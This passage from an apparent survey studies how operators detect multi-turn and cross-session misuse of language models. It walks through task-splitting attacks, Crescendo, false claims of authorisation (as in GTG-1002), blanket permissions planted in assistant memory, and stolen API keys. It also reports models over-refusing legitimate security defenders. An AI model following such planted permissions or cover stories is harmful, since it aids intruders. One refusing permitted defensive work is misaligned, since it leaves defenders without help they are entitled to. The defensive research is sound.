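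A summary can carry a detail from turn 3 to turn 27 if the detail survives every update. Suppose a model updates the summary after each turn and keeps a given detail 95% of the time (an invented figure). After 20 updates, the chance that the detail remains is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An operator can avoid this decay by keeping the original text and summarizing it afresh each time, but then the model has to reread everything. Irrelevant material makes the loss worse. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over many sessions, found that noisy content could make methods that compress a history along a single dimension lose the important signal.

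### When more history makes detection worse

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* examines in detail how much history one type of detector should read. The detector, GradSafe, was originally a method for single prompts. It uses a model's gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect a particular output. GradSafe places the word "Sure" after the user's text, as if the model had agreed to help, and computes the gradient for that answer. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and a reference:

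$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ measures how unlikely the model is to write "Sure" after the text $x$, $\theta_S$ is the set of parameters that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient of known harmful prompts. A score near 1 means the text affects the model much as those prompts do. The method needs access to the model's parameters, but it can run before the model starts its reply.

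To apply GradSafe to conversations, the researchers dropped the assistant's replies and scored windows of $W$ user messages. With messages $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the score of the conversation is that of its most suspicious window:

$$S_W = \max_{1 \le t \le m} S(h_{t-W+1}, \dots, h_t).$$

For five messages and $W = 3$, the windows contain message 1, messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With $W = 1$, the detector judges every message alone. In a separate setting, the researchers joined all the user's messages into one text and scored it once.

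The attacks were the 537 successful conversations from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. The researchers compared them with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, matched to the attacks by number of turns. They also had an older set of 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel. For each setting, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on this synthetic set and then applied it to the real conversations.

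| Harmless conversations | What the detector read | ROC-AUC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three-message windows | 0.984 | 8.74% |
| Real | Three-message windows | 0.761 | 90.85% |
| Synthetic | All messages together | 0.978 | 15.30% |
| Real | All messages together | 0.738 | 90.65% |

An operator who had trusted the synthetic test would have blocked nine out of ten ordinary users. The study attributes this mainly to the difference between polished synthetic text and real conversations, which include emotional outbursts, role-play and questions about sensitive subjects. Most of the synthetic conversations also had only two turns, so they had fewer windows that could reach a high score than the real ones did. The difference in length can't be the whole explanation, because the ROC-AUC fell just as far when the detector scored all the messages once.

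The threshold was also a poor choice for ordinary traffic, because three quarters of the conversations in the synthetic test were attacks, which favours a low threshold. Some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct, since a manual check found jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample and the researchers deliberately left them in. Neither point comes close to explaining a rate of 90%.

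With real conversations, adding history made the detector worse on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then repeated the test on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| What the detector read | Llama, ROC-AUC | Llama, attacks caught | Qwen, ROC-AUC | Qwen, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.561 | 14.5% |
| Two-message windows | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.564 | 14.3% |
| Three-message windows | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.573 | 12.9% |
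| All messages together | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.591 | 9.7% |

The columns for attacks caught show results at a threshold where the detector flags 10% of harmless conversations. On Llama, short windows worked best even in conversations with at least seven user messages. The ROC-AUC in those conversations was about 0.86 for both single messages and two-message windows, 0.837 for three-message windows and 0.741 for the full history.

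The researchers explain this by dilution. A simplified calculation shows how it could work. Suppose that one message contributes a vector pointing exactly in the unsafe direction, and that $k$ other messages contribute vectors of the same length at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine similarity of the sum is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}.$$

It falls from 1 for the harmful message alone to 0.58 with two harmless messages and 0.32 with nine. Real gradients don't add up this neatly, but the example shows how a detector can lose a clear signal even when the harmful message stays the same.

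On Qwen, the full history had the highest ROC-AUC, which the study describes as a reversal of the preferred window size. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because the margins of error for single messages and the full history overlap, and single messages still caught more attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, the full history caught 9.7% of attacks, no better than flagging 10% of conversations at random. The method hardly works on Qwen, which is a more serious problem than the choice of window.

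GradSafe also failed against a different kind of attack. The researchers had an automated version of Crescendo pursue 200 harmful goals against Llama. It succeeded with 149, and technical errors stopped the other 51. GradSafe's ROC-AUC for distinguishing the successful attacks from the same real conversations was 0.502 with single messages and 0.305 with three-message windows. The three-message version therefore rated a random harmless conversation as more suspicious than a random attack about 70% of the time.

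The study attributes this to Crescendo's neutral, formal user messages and to the harmful content appearing in the replies, which the detector never reads. That is consistent with the argument for reading replies, although the study doesn't include a version that does. The comparison also puts the detector at a slight disadvantage, because the Crescendo attacks had only about three user messages on average, while the harmless conversations matched the longer human attacks and so had more chances to produce a high score. The researchers also kept only attacks that had worked on Llama, the model whose gradients GradSafe uses, and a conversation that gets past a model's safety training may well leave little trace in that model's gradients.

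Among the human attacks, those the dataset classes as direct requests were the hardest to detect from single messages, with a ROC-AUC of 0.762, although GradSafe was built for single prompts and should find them easiest. It may respond partly to the odd wording of elaborate jailbreaks rather than to their harmful aim.

The researchers tried to remove the dilution by subtracting the effect of the surrounding messages, but this lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. Filtering out the directions typical of harmless conversations also made the detector worse. A new reference built from multi-turn attacks didn't help either, but that test used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

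### Why another detector benefited from history

JDPI, the detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, gave the opposite result. It flagged less than half as many harmless conversations and missed slightly fewer attacks when the user's earlier messages were included.

JDPI turns a text into a vector using a small language model trained to place harmful texts near each other and away from harmless ones. It then sorts the harmful examples into groups of similar texts, does the same for the harmless ones, and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. For a new text, it measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one. The score is

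$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}},$$

where the constant $T$ sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance. If both prototypes are equally far away, the score is 0.5.

Both studies gave their detectors only the user's messages, so the assistant's replies can't explain the disagreement, but the test data probably explain much of it. The attacks in the JDPI test replace words according to a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns, so a single message may be a list of substitutions or a coded sentence that makes little sense alone. All the messages belong to one task, so the history contains almost nothing irrelevant. A real WildChat conversation can move from a cover letter to a recipe, and joining those messages adds text unrelated to any attack. The human jailbreaks also seem to contain single messages that are suspicious by themselves, which is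 why GradSafe could find many of them without any history.

The detectors were also trained differently. JDPI was trained on complete prompts from the same dataset, each containing all the instructions. A full history looks much like one of these prompts, but a fragment does not. GradSafe's reference came from other people's single prompts, which a long series of joined messages does not resemble.

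The two studies also measure performance differently, and the JDPI test's method favours the version with history. The researchers set JDPI's threshold on complete prompts and then used it for single messages too. A threshold chosen for single messages might have prevented many of the false alarms that made the version without history look so bad. The gradient study avoids this problem because it uses ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

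JDPI also raises more false alarms when it checks repeatedly as the history grows. It flagged 10.98% of harmless prompts when it judged each complete prompt once, but 21.95% of harmless conversations in the turn-by-turn test. A useful history probably contains the related messages and little else. Neither the full text nor the last few turns can guarantee that, because both select messages by position instead of by content.

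### When the attack continues in a new session

Attackers can spread an attack over several conversations, whereas everything so far assumes that it stays within one. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses prompt logs that criminals and other users of AI coding tools had left on their computers. Talos found that splitting risky work over several sessions and files was an effective way around the models' safeguards. Some users also wrote a blanket permission into the assistant's persistent memory, which the assistant reads at the start of each session, so they didn't have to persuade it again. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the pattern was the same across models and platforms.

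These cases are valuable because they are real attacks rather than laboratory ones. But the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and Talos gives no success rate for splitting. The post does show that the attacker's project files and the assistant's memory carry over to the next session, while a detector that works on one conversation at a time starts with no record of earlier ones. An operator can partly correct this by having the detector read the memory file too.

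Outsiders can't easily tell which products track users across sessions. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 ChatGPT sessions in which the safety system reacted to a violation. Each new session started afresh, with no visible sign that the account had a record. The paper concludes that the safety system works only within a session, but allows that slower account-level systems may exist. The second reading is safer, since an operator may review accounts without users noticing. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic identified a misuse campaign by linking evidence across sessions after the fact.

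### Keeping the most suspicious messages

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task into separate queries and how well a defender can detect the attack. They produced 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models can't answer. The attacker uses a weak model without safety training to break each question into innocent-looking parts, sends these to a strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers.

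When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting raised this to 50.6%, while the best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7%. Guessing would get about a quarter of these multiple-choice questions right, so the attacker's real gain is smaller than the increase from 1.3%. Splitting helped much less with o3-mini, which refused little, raising its share of correct answers from 77.7% to 81.2%.

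Llama Guard 3-8B could hardly recognize the parts of an attack when it judged one query at a time. Its ROC-AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues then had the detector judge each user instead of each query. A sliding window over the user's latest queries, fewer than 100, worked well when about half the queries were harmful. It failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed the harmful queries out of the window. The alternative is a buffer that keeps only the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, based on a guard model's score for every query. A language model reads these 30 together and decides whether to block the user.

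A rough calculation shows what the buffer gains. A ROC-AUC of 0.76 is what one would get if the scores of harmful and harmless queries followed bell curves of the same width, with the harmful ones higher by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Take an account with 20 harmful queries among many harmless ones:

| Queries in the account | Harmful queries among the latest 30, on average | Harmful queries among the 30 most suspicious |
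|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 | about 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | about 2 |

The buffer holds several times as many harmful queries as a window of the same size, but harmless queries can still dilute it. If there are enough of them, some will score high by chance and take up slots in the buffer.

Innocent users also look more suspicious as their accounts grow. By the same calculation, the 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless queries score on average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for harmless queries, while a typical harmful query scores only 1 above it. With 2,000 harmless queries, the figure rises to about 2.5. An operator therefore has to compare each buffer with those of accounts of similar size. A language model given the 30 queries may still detect that they are unrelated.

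In the experiments, the buffer raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. The larger model was apparently better at detecting connections between the queries. Harmless padding could still drive up the false positive rate of every classifier tested. The harmless queries made the test harder because they also came from questions about hazardous subjects, though ones that models willingly answer. But the researchers created artificial users by drawing queries at random, so the test doesn't show how the buffer would treat a real person who has worked on one sensitive project for months.

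*Magnet* concludes that defenders should instead separate a user's intent from the capability the user has built up, and track what the system has helped that user produce over time. This is close to applying the sufficiency test from TurnGate to a whole account. It avoids guessing at motives and would also catch an attacker whose every session looks innocent. But a vaccine researcher or a security engineer may build up the same capability for good reasons.

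### What tracking across sessions requires

All these defences need a stable way to tell that two sessions belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around their buffer by opening several accounts. They argue that this takes effort, since each account may need its own payment method or proof of identity, and that frequent switching can itself look unusual. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but they would apply to every user.

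The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* doesn't need to know who owns an account. It groups related activity from many accounts, and when a group reaches a set threshold, a language model reads the conversations together and judges whether they form one campaign. The researchers tested it on attacks hidden in a large volume of simulated traffic from harmless coding sessions. In real traffic, similar requests could also come from a class of students doing the same assignment, so the language model has to distinguish such groups from coordinated attacks.

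The operator must also decide what to store. If it keeps the full text, a reviewer can check an alarm, and a better detector can rescore the text later. Vectors and scores take less space and reveal less at a glance, but they are hard to check and may become useless when the operator replaces the model that produced them. They are also still personal information as long as they are linked to an account.

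The retention period, which is how long the operator keeps this material, limits how slow an attack the detector can catch. Suppose an attacker asks for one of five parts every 12 days. If the operator deletes everything after 30 days, it never holds more than three of the parts at once. If the operator publishes the retention period, the attacker knows how long to wait. The operator could delete the text after 30 days and keep a short record of the alarm scores for longer, but a reviewer would then have to judge an account by scores without the text that produced them.

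Keeping data for longer to catch a few slow attackers means keeping it for all users, and a data leak or a curious employee could expose it. Brown and colleagues' buffer stores far less than a full log, but what it stores is sensitive, because an ordinary person's 30 most suspicious queries may well be about drugs, violence or a frightening illness. *The Violation State* points out that a mistaken flag can also stay with an account permanently. If safety checks start afresh in each session, a false alarm ends with the conversation, but the operator also loses any record of an attack.

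Even unlimited retention would cover only what happens on the operator's own service. In one case Talos examined, the user gave up on a model that refused and moved to an uncensored one, which did the work.

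## Telling an attack from legitimate security work

Even an operator who kept every conversation for years would have to judge what each one was for, which is often hard to tell in computer security. Defenders study the same techniques that attackers use. A malware analyst takes malicious software apart to learn how to remove it. A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its systems, does much of what an intruder would do. Students learn both jobs by practising them.

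Their conversations therefore have many of the features that detectors treat as warning signs. They use the vocabulary of attacks because the field has no other. Their questions become more specific as an investigation narrows, which looks like gradual escalation. An analyst with twenty suspicious files may ask nearly the same question twenty times. Students and planners ask about hypothetical intrusions. After a refusal, people often reply that they have permission, as jailbreakers do.

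### One harmless investigation, turn by turn

The conversation and scores below are invented. An administrator at a small company finds a program on a server, and nobody remembers installing it. The last column is a CUSUM total with an allowance of 0.1 per turn and the alarm set at 1, as in the earlier example.

| Turn | The administrator's message | What a detector may count against it | Score | Total |
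|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the program and asks what it could be | Mentions possible malware | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks how such programs survive a restart | An intruder would ask the same | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Pastes some of the code and asks what it does | Malicious code is now in the history | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Asks the same about a second piece | Repeats an earlier request | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Asks which other machines someone could reach from this one | Moves from understanding to access | 0.4 | 1.1 |
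| 6 | Asks what would remain if an intruder had deleted the logs | Hypothetical case about hiding traces | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | Gets a vague answer, says she is authorised to investigate, and asks again | Retries after a partial refusal and claims authority | 0.5 | 1.8 |

No message scores above 0.5, so a stateless filter with a threshold of 0.7 lets them all through. The running total sets off the alarm at turn 5, when the administrator is trying to find out how far the intrusion has spread. Other kinds of state would not help her much. A written summary would record that the user had supplied malicious code and then asked about reaching other machines, and a history check like THRD's would find a shift towards more sensitive subjects, which is what it looks for.

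At turn 8 she may ask how to lock the intruder out and restore the server, which a defender is much more likely to ask than an attacker. But the detector has to decide at turn 5, before she has asked that question.

### When the text cannot decide

Suppose an attacker could have written exactly the same conversation. Let $P_A(x)$ be the probability that an attacker produces the conversation $x$, and $P_D(x)$ the probability that a defender does. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is an attacker after the detector has read $x$ are

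$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(D \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P_A(x)}{P_D(x)}.$$

If both groups are equally likely to write $x$, the last fraction is 1, so reading the text doesn't change the odds.

The same reasoning limits how well a detector can do over all conversations. Let $\delta(x)$ be the probability that it flags $x$. Its recall is the sum of $\delta(x)P_A(x)$ over all conversations, and its false positive rate among defenders is the sum of $\delta(x)P_D(x)$. The difference is

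$$\text{recall} - \text{FPR} = \sum_x \delta(x)\big(P_A(x) - P_D(x)\big) \le \sum_x \max\big(0,\; P_A(x) - P_D(x)\big) = V.$$

The total variation distance $V$ measures how much attackers' and defenders' texts differ. It is 0 if both groups write the same things equally often and 1 if no conversation could come from both. When $V = 0$, a detector that flags 90% of attackers also flags 90% of defenders, and neither a larger model nor more training data can change that. When $V = 0.3$, a detector that flags 1% of defenders can catch at most 31% of attackers.

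Reading the whole conversation can help because longer texts give the groups more chances to differ. Adding turns can raise $V$ and never lowers it. But attackers who know what defenders ask can choose their messages to bring $V$ down again.

Where the texts coincide, an operator can still use evidence from outside the conversation, or limit what the reply discloses. An invented example shows how the two work together. Suppose one in ten people who send a certain conversation is an attacker. A full reply is worth 10 to a defender and does 200 worth of harm in an attacker's hands. A partial reply explains how to recognise and remove the problem but leaves out working attack code. It is worth 7 to a defender and does 20 worth of harm. If $p$ is the share of attackers, $b$ the benefit and $h$ the harm, the average value of a reply is

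$$(1-p)\,b - p\,h.$$

Now add an identity check that 60% of the defenders pass, but only 2% of the attackers.

| Who is asking | Share of attackers | Full reply | Partial reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without a check | 10% | −11 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Users who passed the check | 0.4% | 9.2 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Users who did not | 21% | −35 | 1.2 | 0 |

Without the check, the partial reply is the best one to give everyone. With it, the operator can give verified users the full reply. The remaining users then look more suspicious than before, although their messages haven't changed and they include 40% of the defenders. The better a verification scheme works, the more suspicious legitimate users look if they can't or don't join.

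OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 includes a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. It compares how the model responds with and without OpenAI's programme for verified security workers. Without the programme, the system flags the chat, or the model declines and offers a safer demonstration. OpenAI describes the task as checking a repair in an authorised environment, but the request mentions neither the repair nor any authorisation. There is no way to tell from the request whether the user is a defender, so the decision has to depend on the account.

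### Where the texts do differ

The argument covers cases where attackers and defenders write the same thing, but it doesn't establish how common those cases are. Some requests have almost no defensive use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of the company's rules, gives ransomware development and mass data theft as examples and says that its safeguards block them by default. For these requests, the text alone may be enough to identify an attack. TurnGate's results also suggest that harmful dialogues differ from benign hard negatives, but the harmless users in that dataset had different aims, so they weren't asking for the same material.

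In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Of these accounts, 84.4% had used Claude for techniques that help an attacker avoid detection. Almost 65% had sought help disguising files or code, and about 55% had worked on disabling or bypassing security tools. An administrator cleaning up a server would have little reason to ask for any of this, although a penetration tester might.

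The study has no comparison group of legitimate security workers, so it can't measure how much attackers differ from them. Anthropic had already caught all 832 accounts, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify, so attackers who wrote like defenders are probably underrepresented.

The most dangerous accounts were not easy to recognise either. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 and found that evasion was about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest. The number of techniques and technical skill were also weak guides. The clearest marker was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others. Only 54 accounts had used Claude for it, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. But the administrator's question at turn 5 is about lateral movement too. Unlike an attacker, she asks where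 an intruder could have gone and doesn't ask the model to go there. A detector is more likely to pick up this difference if it checks the model's replies, or the commands that a coding agent runs, than if it checks only her questions.

Attackers who imitate defenders can ask only for material that defenders also need. A detector that catches anyone who asks for other material slows an attack and may leave it incomplete, but it can't do much about an attacker for whom the defenders' material is enough.

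### Refusals at a defence competition

Requests from real defenders are rare in this research. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) analysed 2,390 of them from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. It measured how often three language models refused to help. Each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, with no separate detector, so the study did not measure alarms from conversation-level detectors.

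The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. Campbell and colleagues then searched the requests for eleven attack-related terms, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for words that suggest authorisation, such as "blue team", the usual name for a defending team. The request counts in the table are estimates calculated from the reported rates.

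| Requests | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without one | 2,270 | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 135 | 21.8% |
| Without one | 2,255 | 11.6% |
| Offensive term and sign of authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |
| Offensive term only | 110 | 28.7% |

Requests with an offensive term were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Campbell and colleagues call the other requests "semantically equivalent", but they compared different requests rather than two wordings of the same request, so those with offensive terms may also have asked for riskier things. Few requests contained these terms, so about 255 of the 291 refusals were for requests without them.

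The models were probably reacting to the subject of a request more than to individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from offensive terms and signs of authorisation, and another to predict them from embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The first had a ROC-AUC of 0.572, hardly better than guessing, and the second had 0.827. Deleting a list of forbidden words from a safety system would not solve the problem.

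The study's most surprising result is that requests stating authorisation were refused more often overall, at 21.8% against 11.6% for those that didn't. This difference rests on more data than the heavily emphasised 50% refusal rate for requests that also had an offensive term, which represents about five refusals out of ten requests.

To test whether the statements caused the refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests to remove the statements. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about eleven refusals. The appendix describes rewriting requests that the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, the rate could only go down, and some of the drop would have happened even without the rewriting, because a model doesn't always respond to the same request in the same way. In the one example the paper prints, the rewritten request still mentions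 a cybersecurity challenge.

Another problem is that a program counted replies as refusals if they contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A complete and helpful analysis of a suspicious file could easily contain both. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and classed 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. (The program found only 12.2% in the full dataset, so the 200 replies can't have been an ordinary random sample.) Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds but that the patterns hold. The second conclusion is less certain, because replies about malware and exploits are more likely to contain these phrases, which could have inflated the difference between requests with and without offensive terms.

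It could also have inflated the differences between tasks. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. The highest rate, 43.8%, was for hardening, which means configuring a system to make it harder to attack. That is odd, since such requests seldom resemble an attack. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task.

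The study still shows that models refused real defenders during an exercise in which every participant had permission, though it doesn't establish how often current models do so. Campbell and colleagues recommend using more of the conversation to work out what a user intends, which they see as a possible way to reduce false alarms. The JDPI test gives them some support, since earlier messages prevented more false alarms than misses. In the Google DeepMind comparison, however, every detector flagged a far larger share of harmless multi-turn security conversations than of ordinary short coding requests. That test was small, but it is closer to the task of a conversation-level detector than the competition data are.

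### Counting repetition without reading it

A detector can also look at how someone behaves instead of what they write. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested such a check in a prototype where several AI agents plan a trip together. The check looks for three things from a single sender: more than eight messages in ten seconds, a message far longer than the sender's earlier ones, and repetition. A message counts as repetition if it shares a four-word sequence with at least two earlier messages. At least two of the four words must be longer than three letters and not common filler.

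Gosmar and Dahl compared the behavioural check with four fixed text patterns on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns, half of which were attacks.

| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by text patterns | Flagged by behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Attack: bursts of messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack: gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Attack: switching senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
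| Harmless: long conversation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless: repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The behavioural check caught 40 of the 50 attacks. It also flagged every harmless conversation in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Combining the two methods caught all 50 attacks but left the 25 false alarms.

The perfect scores suggest that the synthetic conversations closely matched the detection rules, so neither the 40 nor the 25 predicts performance in real use. But any check that counts repeated phrases can raise false alarms like these, because it responds to repetition in both attacks and legitimate work and ignores the content that distinguishes them. For example, an analyst who asks what each of twenty files does would trigger the check at the third file.

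Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing the result to a language model or a coordinating system as one signal among several. They didn't run a language model on these conversations. In their larger test of mostly single messages, the text patterns flagged 50 of 500 harmless messages, many of which quoted attacks or discussed vulnerabilities on purpose. The language model Gemma 4 12B cleared 27 of those but wrongly flagged 57 harmless messages in all, so reading the content removed some false alarms and added others.

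### Why a stated purpose proves little

The administrator in the example says at turn 7 that she has permission. How much this should count depends on how often each group says it:

$$\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{defender})}.$$

If attackers claim to be authorised as often as defenders do, the claim doesn't help a detector tell them apart. If attackers claim it more often, it is evidence against the user. At the defence competition, about 5.6% of requests contained words that suggested authorisation. If more than 5.6% of attackers' messages contained such words, a model that became more cautious after reading them would be right on average, even though it would be wrong to do so with any student in the competition. Defenders elsewhere may use such words more often, since the students were busy and had no reason to justify themselves until a model refused.

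Capable attackers do make such claims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

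Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The false purpose and the splitting made each other more believable, because a real security test also consists of a series of scans and password checks. The users in the Talos logs who saved a blanket permission in the assistant's memory relied on the same kind of unsupported claim.

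Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company then took ten days to map the operation's full extent, banning accounts as it found them. This supports monitoring over long periods and many sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say which signals triggered detection or how often they occur in legitimate work. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. An authorised automated test is also fast and persistent, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on the same open-source tools that testers use. The operation was a crime because the 30 organisations hadn't agreed to it, and Claude couldn't have established from any conversation whether they had.

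The report is also the company's own account of how its product was misused. It includes no transcripts that outsiders could use to check how convincing the cover story was.

### Verified access for security workers

Because users can claim anything in a conversation, AI companies have begun to check them outside it. OpenAI started a pilot programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). By April, the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* works similarly. Approved users get fewer refusals for security work, but the general rules still apply.

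The table shows the main terms as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as incident response and malware analysis | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
| Penetration testing and writing attack code | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users |
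| Most sensitive level | Separate approval for the model GPT-6 Cyber | Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |
| What individuals need | Age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, hardware security key | Paid plan, government photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
| Work for customers | No access for customers or use in customer-facing products | Separate approval for each service or product |
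| Storage of conversations | No exemption from storage by default | Storage required, with some exemptions |

These checks supply evidence that a conversation can't. Anthropic's Red Team Access, for instance, requires an in-house team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This addresses authorization, the fact that mattered in the GTG-1002 case, although Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for later tests.

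Approval doesn't remove every restriction. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users on several of its newest models, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a verified defender may still have to use an older model. Users or their organisations must also turn Daybreak on. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service to make it unavailable.

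These programmes still exclude many legitimate users. Neither company lets independent penetration testers apply for the offensive levels as individuals. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Students under 18 can't join Daybreak on their own, and people on free plans can't join either programme. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for rejecting an organisation, such as being subject to laws that could let a government compel access, or mainly serving military or police customers.

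The wait for approval excludes other people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. A security team can apply in advance, but the administrator in the example probably didn't think of herself as a security worker until she found the program on her server, and two days is a long time to leave an intruder there.

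Verification establishes who opened an account, but an attacker may be the one using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a model, and used one of them to run further attacks for about three weeks. The verification programme requires organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would have cut that period by two thirds. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer accepts long-lived keys at all.

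A good record can be misleading too. The same report describes an extortionist who claimed that two of the companies he was extorting had paid him legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. These rewards, called bug bounties, are a normal source of income for the independent researchers Defense Access is meant to serve. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

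The companies have published little about how often they block legitimate users. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still see blocks on permitted work, but its programme page gives no rate. In *Cyber Safety*, from early 2026, OpenAI said its monitors might mistake legitimate work for an attack and send it to a less capable model. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Even if that was correct, the monitors could still affect a large share of security work. If security work makes up 1% of all requests and the monitors redirect 0.1% of all requests, they could be redirecting one security request in ten.

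Individual reports show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude Code blocked a request in April to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a program for tracking changes to code.

The verification programmes could provide better data. Nearly all verified users should be legitimate, and the companies store many of their conversations. The companies could run their standard safeguards on these conversations, without acting on the results, to measure how often the safeguards flag real defenders over whole conversations. The figure would probably be too low for security workers in general, because users who pass these checks tend to come from established organisations. It would still be far more useful to an operator than the share of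 all traffic that is flagged.

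## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the defence

An operator who lowers a detector's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. If harmless users outnumber attackers by thousands to one, nearly every alarm can be false, even with a false positive rate that looks tiny in a published test.

### Why most alarms are false

The formula that Corll built from suspicious text patterns had 90.8% recall and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Suppose an operator runs a detector with these rates on one million conversations, and 100 of them are attacks (an invented figure). The expected numbers of alarms are

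$$100 \times 0.908 \approx 91 \text{ true}, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.012 \approx 12{,}000 \text{ false}.$$

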